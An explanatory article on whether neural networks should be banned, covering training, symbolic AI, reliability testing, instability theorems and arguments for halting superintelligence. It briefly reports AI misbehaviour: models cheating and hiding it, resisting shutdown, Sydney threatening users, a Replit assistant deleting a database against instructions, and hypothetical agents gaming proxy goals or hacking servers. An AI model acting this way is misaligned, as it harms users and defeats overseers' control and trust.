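# Should neural networks be banned or restricted as a class of AI?

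## Neural networks, their alternatives and three kinds of ban

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple numerical units joined by connections of differing strength. These strengths, called weights, come from training on data rather than from a programmer. Almost all of today's powerful artificial intelligence (AI) works this way, including chatbots, image recognisers and software agents that operate a web browser or command line. Engineers, safety researchers and lawmakers have all asked whether governments should ban or restrict neural networks as a class, but they have had different reasons for asking and have not always meant the same thing by a ban.

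### How a network comes to do what it does

Take a single unit with two inputs. Suppose it receives two measurements of a spot on a medical scan, the spot's brightness and the raggedness of its edge, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function, a fixed formula that determines how much of the sum goes on to the next unit. A popular one turns every negative number into 0 and leaves the rest alone. With weights of 2 and 3 and a constant of −2, the unit computes

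output = max(0, 2 × brightness + 3 × raggedness − 2)

A spot with brightness 0.8 and raggedness 0.5 gives 1.6 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.1. A fainter, smoother spot, at 0.4 and 0.2, gives −0.6, which the activation function turns into 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) builds networks out of such units, usually in layers, with each unit taking in the outputs of the layer before. A theorem shows that enough units together can approximate any continuous function, but it proves only that suitable weights exist, not how to find them.

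Training is the search for these weights. Suppose a biopsy shows that the first spot was harmless, so the output should have been 0 instead of 1.1. Cutting the brightness weight by 0.1 would lower the output by 0.08, and the same cut in the raggedness weight would lower it by 0.05. The training program makes small changes like these, then repeats the process with more examples an enormous number of times.

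Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto researcher who did much to establish the method, described two ways of choosing changes to a network's weights in an interview for Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). The slow way is to alter one weight, test the network on a batch of examples, keep the change if the results improve, and move to the next. Back-propagation, the method used in practice, works backwards from the error at the output and calculates for every weight at once whether it should go up or down. Hinton said this is a billion times faster in a network with a billion weights.

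MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) describes a network that detects hot dogs in photographs. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000 input units, one for each pixel. If the next layer has 3,000 units, the connections between those two layers alone have 30 million weights. After training, units in the first layer may respond to edges, those in the next to corners, and later ones to shapes, though no one programs them to detect these features. Chatbots use far larger networks with a different layout, but they work on the same principle. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next word, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on ratings of its answers.

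In *Learning Machine Learning*, Lewis and Denning (2018) answer the question of how one programs a neural network with "You don't." People still choose the data, the layout of the units and the measure of success. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned without any human games. Its developers supplied the rules and a way of telling who had won, and the program played against itself until it was making moves that, according to Lewis and Denning, people had not found in more than 2,500 years of play. The developers wrote the training procedure, but they could not have written those moves themselves.

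### Rules, logic and mixtures

A hand-written alternative to the scan reader might be a single rule that flags any spot wider than 8 millimetres with a ragged edge. A doctor can read that rule and object that 8 should be 6, and a programmer can change it in a minute. Symbolic AI applies this approach more ambitiously, using explicit rules, logic and stored facts that people can read. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, spent his career on it. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) describes a form called logical AI, in which a program represents its facts and goals as sentences in a mathematical language and infers from them what to do.

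Such systems have had real successes. MYCIN, a medical program from 1974, used knowledge its builders had gathered by interviewing experts. By McCarthy's account, it diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students or practising doctors, as long as its users kept within its limits. Those limits were severe, since MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms and treatments but none for patients, death or the passage of time. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched very quickly through possible positions and also did not use a neural network.

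One reason not to write every program by hand is that people can't always explain how they do a task. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the software engineer David Parnas, a critic of neural networks, recalls that his early teachers in AI told students to build character-recognition programs by asking people how they tell an "8" from a "B". People could tell the characters apart, but the rules they offered failed whenever anyone tried them. Albarghouthi similarly notes that nobody has a mathematical definition of correctly recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, which is why engineers turned to learning from examples. The lack of a definition also limits what anyone could later prove about a system's correctness.

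Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with symbolic parts such as planners or theorem provers. The AI researcher Walid Saba argues for a similar design in *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*. He compares two machines asked for the value of 3 × (5 + 2). One has definitions of addition and multiplication, so it can work out any such sum and show its steps. The other has seen many worked examples and answers by resemblance to them. (This simplifies what trained networks do, and many researchers would dispute it.) Saba would still use networks, since he thinks learning from data may be the only suitable method for recognising images, but he wants the network to be one module among many, with other modules handling logic and planning.

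### Three complaints that people run together

The simplest complaint about neural networks is that they are unreliable. They do well on inputs like those in their training data but can go badly wrong on others. Albarghouthi cites work in which slight vandalism to a stop sign could make a vehicle's vision system miss it. Such errors matter far more when a network controls a car's brakes than when it sorts a photo album.

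A system is opaque when people cannot tell from its inner workings why it behaves as it does. The single unit above is not opaque, because anyone can see that raggedness counts for more than brightness. Opacity arises from the size of trained networks and the way they store what they have learned. Hinton explains in Ford's interview that each concept corresponds to activity across many units, and each unit plays a part in many concepts, so an engineer can learn almost nothing by looking at one weight. In 2018, Lewis and Denning called the result "enormous, incomprehensible matrices of weights" and saw no hope of working out what they meant. How much progress researchers have made since then is one of the main points in dispute.

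An AI system can be unreliable or opaque without being both. Around 1964 Robert Dupchak, a graduate student whom Parnas knew, built a small box that played a guessing game with coins and consistently beat Parnas and others who tried it. It recorded its opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat. This method was transparent, but anyone who knew it could beat the box. A network that reads handwritten digits may be right nearly every time, though nobody can explain why.

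The third complaint is that a trained system may pursue goals nobody chose. Training raises a score that is only a proxy for what the developers want. Suppose a company trains an agent to settle customers' complaints and counts a complaint as settled once the customer stops writing. An agent that wears customers down will score as well as one that helps them, even though no line of code specifies wearing them down. A goal here means an outcome that the system's behaviour keeps steering towards as circumstances change, whether or not the system wants anything. There is little room for this in a tumour detector, which returns a number and stops, but a lot in an agent that acts over hundreds of steps.

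Critics' complaints call for different remedies, which can conflict. Engineering that makes a system more competent fully solves unreliability, but it makes matters worse if the system is competent at something nobody asked for. An official rule may also address only one complaint. In February 2018 Mounir Mahjoubi, then France's digital minister, told the National Assembly that the civil service could not use an algorithm that nobody could explain, as Lesk recounts in *Fragility and Intelligibility of Deep Learning for Libraries*. Such a rule bars a program that works if nobody can explain it, but still allows an explainable program that does not work.

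### Three things a ban could target

A ban by method forbids systems built in a certain way, for example with neural networks. A ban by capability forbids systems that can do certain things, however they are built. A ban by use forbids using any AI system for certain purposes. The table shows how these bans differ by applying an example of each to a tumour detector that reads scans, a homework chatbot that runs on a small model, and an autonomous agent skilled enough to find and exploit security holes. It also includes MYCIN for comparison.

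| System | Method: no neural networks | Capability: no system that can break into computers unaided | Use: no AI that diagnoses patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour detector | Banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Homework chatbot | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Autonomous agent | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| MYCIN | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |

The ban by method would prohibit all three modern systems regardless of how dangerous each one is, and it would allow a symbolic program that could break into computers, if someone managed to write one. It would also have to define neural networks. Albarghouthi remarks that deep learning, the usual name for training networks with many layers, has no rigorous definition, and settles for describing networks as graphs of operations on real numbers. Read literally, that description covers much of ordinary statistics. For example, the single unit above, without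 its activation function, is the formula that statisticians fit in linear regression.

The ban by capability permits the small chatbot, but chatbots and agents are less distinct than they appear in the table. Often both use the same model, and a developer turns a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to tools. A regulator who bans the model because of what it could do as an agent also bans the chatbot.

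Bans by use have a different gap. They bind people who use a system for a forbidden purpose, but an agent can do something forbidden that no person chose. For example, a user might ask for something lawful, and the agent might break into a server because that was the shortest route. A rule about use fits the tumour detector fairly well, though, since the harm depends on where a hospital installs it and who checks the result. Parnas takes a roughly similar view, that AI methods are least risky where a wrong answer, or no answer, is acceptable.

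### What McCarthy, Parnas and Hinton said

Three remarks by well-known computer scientists keep turning up in arguments for a ban, and each supports less than its users tend to claim.

Saba credits McCarthy with predicting that people who built AI by empirical methods, such as neural networks or evolutionary models, might succeed without understanding what they had built. McCarthy's own claim was narrower. In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a paper for a 1996 talk, he wrote that understanding human-level AI logically would be "much more scientifically satisfying" than getting "an intelligent but incomprehensible result" from a computerised evolutionary process. He foresaw opacity, but his objection was the loss to science, and he said nothing there about danger. In lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) accepted that a learning system might reach human-level performance without that understanding,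 and he expected approaches that imitate biology, including neural nets, to work eventually. He saw the logical and biological camps as being in a race. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that McCarthy's founding proposal for the field listed "neuron nets" among the topics to study.

Parnas comes much closer to demanding restriction. In 2017 he wrote that computers ought to run on programs that people can show will behave correctly in every circumstance the machine could meet. He concluded that "Verifiable algorithms are preferable to heuristics", meaning rules of thumb that do not always give the right answer. He had held to that standard for decades. In June 1985 he resigned from a panel on computing for the United States' planned missile defence because he believed the software could not be trustworthy, and he set out his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. That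 was a year before the paper by Hinton and two colleagues that made back-propagation widely known. A great deal of hand-written software also fails his standard, so his argument is more about proof than about neural networks. His claim that conventional programs generally do better is weaker. In 2012 two of Hinton's students had entered a neural network in a public image-recognition contest and, as Hinton told Ford, got almost half the error rate of the best rival systems. Within two years specialists in the field had switched to neural networks.

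Hinton's own remark is the easiest to misuse. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he told the news site Axios in 2017, speaking of back-propagation, in an article that Slashdot excerpted under the title *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over*. The article reported his view that significant progress in AI would probably require entirely new methods. When Ford asked him about it, Hinton said that the report had left out the context, that he had been talking about how the brain learns, and that to stop using back-propagation "would be crazy". He was not talking about safety in either account. His public warnings about the dangers of AI came when he left Google in 2023, as Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, and should be considered separately.

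People who want neural networks restricted combine these complaints and targets in different ways. Some engineers, among them the computer scientist Eerke Boiten, argue that neural networks are too unreliable and opaque to use in serious systems at all. A second group fears that AI will pursue goals nobody chose, and wants to halt the most advanced AI before anyone builds a system that can't be controlled. Several draft laws and treaties would do this by limiting capability. A third group would let the work continue but move it to symbolic or neurosymbolic systems that people can check. Opponents of all three groups think a ban would throw away large benefits and could not work. Others would not restrict the method itself. They would either restrict particular uses and approve products one at a time, or license, audit and slow the few companies that train the most capable models.

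## The engineering case against neural networks

In December 2024 Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, wrote in an article for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, that using current AI, by which he means systems built on large neural networks, is irresponsible in serious contexts. He spent his first 20 years of research on formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to show that software meets a precise specification. He holds that the usual tools for managing complex software don't apply to these systems for foundational reasons, so waiting for better technology will not help.

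### Software made of parts

Boiten's argument starts from how engineers trust a large program. In a payroll system, for example, one part might work out income tax and another subtract it from gross pay. A programmer can check the tax part against the official tables without looking at anything else. Once it passes, a programmer writing the subtraction part needs to know only what the tax part takes in and what it returns. If both parts are right and fit together properly, the system is right. Researchers call this property compositionality, meaning that people can understand the whole from what its parts mean and how they combine. It lets separate teams build and verify parts at the same time, and reuse a part elsewhere without checking it again.

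According to Boiten, a neural network has many units but no parts in this sense. Each unit follows a simple formula, like the one that scored spots on a scan, but the formulas and wiring explain little about what the whole network does. Boiten calls such behaviour emergent, and says that emergence and compositionality, as he informally defines them, are almost exact opposites. A chatbot's network has no separate tax part that someone could verify alone or reuse in another system. Engineers also have no intermediate design to check during development, more detailed than the specification but less detailed than the weights.

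This limits human oversight too. If Boiten is right that a network contains no representation of its reasoning, an official who reviews its refusal of a loan cannot inspect that reasoning and has to start again from the application form. Walid Saba argues in *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, published in Communications of the ACM, that explaining an output means running the computation backwards to the original inputs, and that networks don't keep the symbolic structure this requires. He reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers explainability "not necessary". Whether trained networks lack meaningful inner structure is an empirical question that interpretability researchers are studying.

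If engineers can't gain confidence in a system while they build it, they have to get it by testing the finished system. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each in one of 256 shades, has more possible forms than a 1 followed by 24,000 zeros, far too many to test. Hand-written programs also have too many possible inputs, but testers can use their structure to decide which ones to try. The rule that flags any spot wider than 8 millimetres with a ragged edge has two conditions, so a tester can try all four combinations, plus a few widths close to 8. Engineers call this coverage, and Boiten says the idea has no useful meaning for a network, because the entire system takes part in every computation. Many AI systems also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, so one correct answer doesn't show how often the system will get that question right.

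Neural networks are also harder to fix without causing new errors. Changing 8 to 6 in the scan rule affects only ragged spots between 6 and 8 millimetres wide. Retraining a network on the spots it misjudged changes weights that also affect how it classifies other spots, so new errors are likely and hard to find. Boiten says this makes regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change to see whether anything else broke) impossible. Developers can still rerun old tests on a retrained network and learn from a failure, but a pass no longer gives them any reason to expect correct results on inputs they didn't test. Conventional software has a milder version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit.

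Boiten concludes that "professional responsibility dictates the avoidance of them in any serious application". He allows current systems as components of larger ones, in limited roles where people or other software can reliably detect and manage their errors. He also allows them in fields such as weather prediction, where people have always expected stochastic forecasts rather than certainty. He thinks hybrids of networks with explicit knowledge or theorem proving should be possible, and would love to see compositional networks, though that looks difficult.

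He is addressing the duty of engineers and does not ask for a law. A law modelled on his view would ban neural networks as a method but allow exceptions for particular uses, and its effect would depend heavily on how "reliably" was defined. Having a radiologist also read every scan might qualify a tumour detector for an exception, but only if the radiologist catches what the network misses.

### How far testing can go

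Boiten argues that tests of a whole system can cover only a tiny share of its possible inputs. Techdirt, in a sympathetic account of his article, goes further and claims that nobody can usefully test these systems even to find out how unreliable they are. Boiten is right about the share, but an opinion poll can be accurate even though it also reaches only a tiny share of voters.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and testers draw n inputs at random from that same use. The chance that it passes every test is

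(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 100 and n is 300, this comes to about 0.05. A system that bad would get through 300 tests only one time in twenty, so after a clean run the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. For the general rule, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, which gives an upper bound of

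p ≈ 3/n

This formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Three thousand tests without a failure support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, whether the system reads thumbnails or full-size scans. Techdirt's claim is therefore wrong for moderate failure rates if the tests resemble real use, but that condition is hard to meet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at the other.

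Testing becomes impractical when the tolerable failure rate is very small. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most often quoted requirement is for civil airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at exactly that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. To show a rate of one per billion hours with 95% confidence, testers need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

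Systems that act only occasionally are easier to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a first failure if a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. They assumed each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system receives an input | Expected test time |
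|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 31.7 years |
| Once a day | 1.32 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

A flight controller belongs in the top row because it receives ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli thought the lower rows were optimistic, because slower systems usually need longer for each input and someone still has to decide whether each answer was right. Checking a tumour detector's answer requires a scan with a known diagnosis. But a hospital with thousands of such scans could measure a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and the detector can process archived scans much faster than new patients arrive.

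### The same sum for hand-written software

Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional software in 1993, while at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their calculation depends only on whether a program passes or fails, so it applies equally to programs built from rules and those built from weights.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether alternating tests and repairs would do better. In one experiment they cited, testers removed bugs from a program one by one. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the testers would have had to remove 23 bugs before the program met the airliner standard, and waiting for the last one to appear would alone have taken about 340,000 years. They also cite data on large systems in which a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

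Engineers cannot count on preventing failures by writing a program several times and taking a vote. If three versions each failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts, apparently because programmers make mistakes in the same places.

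So testing alone could not justify the software in an airliner either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level but also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini report that the airliner figure excluded software faults.

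Confidence at these levels has to come from the design. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal specification and verification are only tractable if engineers have designed the system to suit them, and that reliability analysis needs a small number of components with simple interactions, which is again compositionality. The testing arithmetic therefore doesn't distinguish neural networks from other software, and Boiten's case depends on his claim that networks offer no evidence from design. If someone found a way to verify a large network piece by piece, most of his case would fail.

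Defenders of networks can add that, as Butler and Finelli admit, no experiment could show which design method produces more reliable software at the level airliners require, so the choice has to rest on extrapolation or reasoning. Nobody has shown by measurement that modular, verified code fails less than once in a billion hours. Conventional engineers do have an argument whose steps other engineers can inspect and dispute, which seems a real advantage, though a smaller one than proof.

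### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

Boiten is concerned with what engineers can show about a network, while mathematicians at Cambridge and Oslo have asked the more basic question of whether training can find a good network at all. A network is stable if a small change in its input never causes a large change in its output. The vehicle that missed a slightly vandalised stop sign had an unstable network. In *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) address the paradox that training finds unstable networks even where stable ones exist. They prove that for some problems a stable and accurate network exists but no algorithm can compute it, whatever the amount of data or computing power. According to a lecture abstract from the University of Oslo, one version of this limit is that no algorithm, even one that makes random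 choices, can compute such a network to one-digit accuracy with a probability better than 1/2.

A toy problem shows how a solution can exist that no algorithm can reliably find. Suppose a network has a single weight w, between 0 and 1, and training must make a × w as small as possible, where the number a comes from the data. The best w is 0 if a is positive and 1 if a is negative. The algorithm can read only a finite number of a's decimal places. If they are all zeros, a could still be slightly above or below zero. A best weight exists in either case, but the algorithm can only guess which it is. The real theorems concern much more complex problems, but the obstacle is roughly the same. Antun told the University of Cambridge that "you can never get the perfect information to build the required neural network".

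A related theorem applies more directly to everyday practice, in which developers normally fix the number of layers and units before training. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* that, for a large family of yes-or-no classification problems, this practice leads to a network that is either inaccurate or unstable. In the unstable case, arbitrarily small changes to no more than two of the input numbers can flip the answer, even on examples from the training data. More data doesn't solve the problem, and training on deliberately altered examples improves stability but reduces accuracy. Their proof shows that this happens because the network learns a feature that goes along with the right answer in the data but is itself fragile. Stable and accurate networks exist for the same problems, but their size has to vary with the data.

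These results are strong, but critics of neural networks can easily overstate what they show. A proof that no algorithm can solve some problems does not establish whether reading mammograms is one of them. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020), written by researchers who build images from scanner data, interprets the work as showing that no training algorithm succeeds in general, but that one does exist, under stated conditions, for useful tasks such as Fourier imaging from sparse data. Colbrook and his co-authors built such networks, called FIRENETs, and proved them stable. Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that instability may be curable, but that the method will have to change.

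The theorems also don't show that hand-written rules would do better on the same tasks, so they don't support replacing neural networks with rules. The mathematicians compare their findings with those of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who proved that some statements have no proof and that some problems can't be solved by any algorithm. Turing's result applies to every ordinary program, yet it didn't stop people from writing software. According to the Cambridge statement, the researchers don't think all AI is inherently flawed. They think it is reliable only in specific areas, using specific methods, and they want a theory that identifies those areas and methods. A sensible regulator would therefore ask for evidence of stability in each application.

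### Safety arguments from operating data

One reply to Boiten is that engineers can combine weak evidence from several sources. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a stated job in stated conditions. Its main measure is the probability that the network fails on a random demand, such as one camera image. Evidence from the network's design and training gives assessors some initial confidence that this probability is below a certain limit, and the network's record in use then adds to their confidence. Standard Bayesian statistics would require assessors to say how likely every possible failure rate is, which leaves room for optimistic guesses. Zhao and colleagues ask for only one or two such judgements and assume the worst about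 the rest.

Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a network fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and the job requires at most one failure in 1,000. The worst case is that a good network fails exactly once in 10,000 demands, and that a bad one only just misses the requirement, which makes it hard to catch. After n demands without a failure, their confidence that the network is good enough is at least

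0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This gives about 96% confidence after 1,000 demands without a failure and just over 99% after 3,000. Testing alone would take about 4,600 such demands to reach 99%, so the initial judgement reduces the testing needed by about a third.

For a limit of one failure in a billion, however, the same reasoning still requires three billion demands without a failure, and assessors who were already 90% sure that the rate was no higher than one in ten billion. They could get that confidence only from the design, and Boiten objects that a neural network's design provides none. Zhao and colleagues concede part of this. They say verification can show that a network's output is stable for inputs close to a given one, but that this evidence alone is not enough to justify a claim about the whole system's safety.

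The method also assumes that the network and its conditions of use don't change, and that each demand is independent of the last. Frames from a camera in a moving car aren't independent, since each looks much like the one before, although Zhao and colleagues think the effect is probably negligible when failures are rare. Frequent retraining is a worse problem. A company that updates its chatbot every few months has to start a new record each time or justify carrying the old one over. People who try to trick a system also change the mix of inputs.

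Still, the argument is respectable when a fixed network answers separate requests and needs only moderate reliability, and Boiten's article does not address it. Zhao and colleagues also describe a design in which a simpler classifier, small enough for engineers to verify, takes over whenever the main network's confidence is low. This design would nearly meet Boiten's exception for errors that someone can detect and manage, as long as the main network's confidence drops when it is about to be wrong.

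### Human experts are opaque too

No one has a specification for a radiologist, and medical schools don't verify trainees part by part. Even an experienced doctor often cannot say why one shadow looks worse than another. Society accepts doctors based on their examinations and record, so it may seem inconsistent to refuse a neural network with a better record. Littlewood and Strigini made a version of this argument about robotic surgery in 1993. They noted that human surgeons fail fairly often, so even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk to patients, partly by operating where a surgeon could not.

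Comparing a neural network with human performance is most useful where human error is common, because the number of test cases needed is manageable. If specialists miss 1 case in 100, a few hundred representative cases will show whether a network is in the same range, and a few thousand will show whether it is much better. The comparison is far less useful for a flight controller, which has to meet a standard of reliability far beyond anything a person could demonstrate.

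The Cambridge statement suggests that people are usually good at noticing when they have got something wrong, whereas many AI systems are not. A surgeon who is unsure, for example, can stop and ask a colleague. Colbrook said that AI mistakes are acceptable in some situations, but that the AI has to be honest about them, and that with many systems there is no way to tell a confident decision from a doubtful one.

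Copies of a neural network also share its errors. If a thousand hospitals run copies of one network, they will all miss the same tumour, whereas two doctors with different training will not always do so. Knight and Leveson found shared failures even among programs written by separate teams. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should be wary of getting it from another copy, or from a similar network trained on much the same data.

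So opacity alone seems a poor reason to keep neural networks out of work that humans already do, since human reasoning is also opaque. A fair test would compare how often networks and humans fail, how they fail, and who notices.

### Boiten's forecast after two years of progress

Boiten ended by saying that he believed generative AI was a dead end, though he would be happy to be wrong. He predicted that exponential growth in data and effort would bring modest gains in plausibility but "no foundational increase in reliability". The models of 2025 and 2026 are a test of that prediction.

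*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured 15 models released over 24 months on two sets of tasks for agents. It separated reliability from the usual score, the share of tasks an agent completes. For example, two agents can each succeed 80% of the time, though one always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and always fails the other two, while the other has an 80% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A user can learn to work around the first agent's two bad tasks, but can never be sure the second agent will complete a task. The paper scores consistency by taking an agent's success rate s on each task, computing (2s − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. The first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.36.

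The researchers also reworded instructions, reordered data and made tools fail to see how much an agent's performance dropped, and they checked whether its stated confidence matched its results. Over the two years, accuracy rose clearly but overall reliability improved only a little, and the pattern was much the same at every major developer.

This fits the second half of Boiten's forecast better than the first. Agents that complete more tasks have gained more than plausibility, so he underrated the progress in capability. He looks closer to right about reliability, though it did improve slightly, and the measurements do not cover models released after the study. The overall score also takes off points when an agent reaches the right result by a different route or at a different cost, which an auditor might care about but many users would not. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the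 average so that it would not hide rare disasters. In one of the incidents that prompted their work, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Boiten's exception for detectable errors would not have covered that case, because detecting the error afterwards did not undo the deletion.

His exception could allow neural networks to be used widely for writing software. In *AI for software engineering* (2025, revised April 2026), Bertrand Meyer starts from the premise that programs are useful only if they are correct or very nearly so. He would have AI write the code and then use formal specifications and proof tools to prove it correct. The model that wrote the code can be opaque, because the proof concerns the program and not the network. But this approach requires someone to specify what the program should do, and nobody has managed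 to do so for recognising a tumour.

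## The case for halting advanced AI because it cannot be controlled

Boiten would allow a neural network in a serious system if people or other software can reliably catch its errors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, expect that nobody will be able to do this for superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that governments must stop companies from building superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, also wants this ban. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, adds the more theoretical claim that no one can ever guarantee control over such a system.

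### From grown systems to a halt

These writers word the argument differently, but its steps are roughly as follows.

1. Developers grow neural networks through training and do not design them.
2. As a result, nobody can reliably read a network's goals or reliably set them.
3. Good behaviour in tests does not show how a much more capable system will behave.
4. If a superintelligence has the wrong goals, people may get no chance to correct the mistake.
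5. So development has to stop before anyone builds one.

The claim that AI systems are grown describes how they are trained. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, Miotti wrote that engineers grow AI systems from enormous amounts of data instead of coding them line by line, and that the results are opaque even to their developers. He cited Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that people understand maybe three percent of what happens inside AI models. That kind of understanding can't be measured in units, so the figure is only an impression, though it comes from someone who sells the product.

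Training rewards a proxy for what developers want, as with the agent that settled complaints by wearing customers down, and the finished weights contain no readable list of what the system ended up pursuing. *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists behaviour that no developer asked for. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, threatened users. Other models have reportedly cheated on tasks and tried to hide it, and some have resisted shutdown in extreme experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody can tell which of these cases are signs of danger, because nobody has worked out what was going on inside the models.

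The claim about tests is a stricter version of a limit that already applies to ordinary software, where passing tests means little unless they resemble real use. A developer can safely test only a system that could not do terrible harm if the test went badly. The concern is about systems that could do such harm, so the tests differ from real use in the way that matters most. For example, testing an agent too weak to deceive its supervisors does not show whether it would deceive them if it could.

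Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, warns of irreversible failure in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, whereas a superintelligence could do all three. He recalls that before the first atomic test some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculation, found the danger extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne argues that no one has done a comparable calculation for superintelligence, and that leading AI scientists see no technical means of controlling it. His argument is a good reason to demand such a calculation, but it does not show what the result would be.

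Miotti also argues that even if a scientist found a way to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from building one without using that method. He therefore wants a law and an international agreement rather than promises from companies, and MIRI has drafted a treaty for the same reason. He also thinks time is short, since better algorithms and chips could reduce the resources needed to build superintelligence until nobody can monitor who is building it.

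The halt need not be permanent. In 2025, Browne and more than 800 other public figures called for a prohibition that would last until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and the public consents. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason in principle why people couldn't build an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues what people intend, if they had different formal tools and understood much better what they were doing.

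One objection is that researchers can't learn to control advanced AI without building it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this made somewhat more sense in 2015, and that existing models now have enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades. This reply is a little hard to reconcile with their doubts about testing, because if lessons from weak systems don't carry over to strong ones, decades of work on today's models might not be enough either. They could answer that knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour carries over better than a record of the behaviour, just as knowing why a bridge stands is a better guide to whether a longer one will stand than a list of lorries that crossed safely. Nobody has yet shown that this is true of neural networks.

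### Neural networks or any superintelligence

Only part of this argument is about neural networks. The claims that developers grow their systems and can't read the goals inside them apply to networks and to anything else produced by an automated search, including the evolutionary programs McCarthy disliked. They don't apply to a program whose goals are written in its code as sentences a person can read. Testing would also matter less for such a program, since an inspector could look for some kinds of problems without running it.

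The claim about irreversible failure applies to any superintelligence. Suppose someone built one entirely from hand-written rules and gave it the goal of reducing the number of open complaints. Anyone could read the goal, but it would still be the wrong one, and the system could be just as hard to stop. Miotti's point about competition doesn't depend on how the system is built either.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider neural networks a dead end for alignment, though effective for making systems more capable, and "strongly recommend against this entire AI paradigm". They also call the symbolic AI of the 1950s to 1990s misguided and say it failed for fairly obvious reasons. A ban on neural networks would therefore remove what they see as a needless difficulty but not the danger, and it would also forbid much that their argument gives no reason to forbid.

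A tumour detector can miss cancers, but it cannot pursue a goal over many steps or stop a hospital from switching it off. The ban that Miotti defends in the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* therefore covers systems able to outsmart and overpower people. *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes the target as "a single research program", the research on the path to smarter-than-human AI, and compares the ban with the one on chemical weapons. Narrow AI such as the detector fits neither description. General-purpose models are harder to place, because the same training that improves a homework chatbot also moves it closer to smarter-than-human AI.

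### What Rice's theorem rules out

Yampolskiy's claim about guarantees is more modest than it can sound. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, a Scientific American opinion article in favour of a global pause, recounts a debate in which he agreed that solutions to alignment can only ever be probabilistic but thought they might still be better than nothing.

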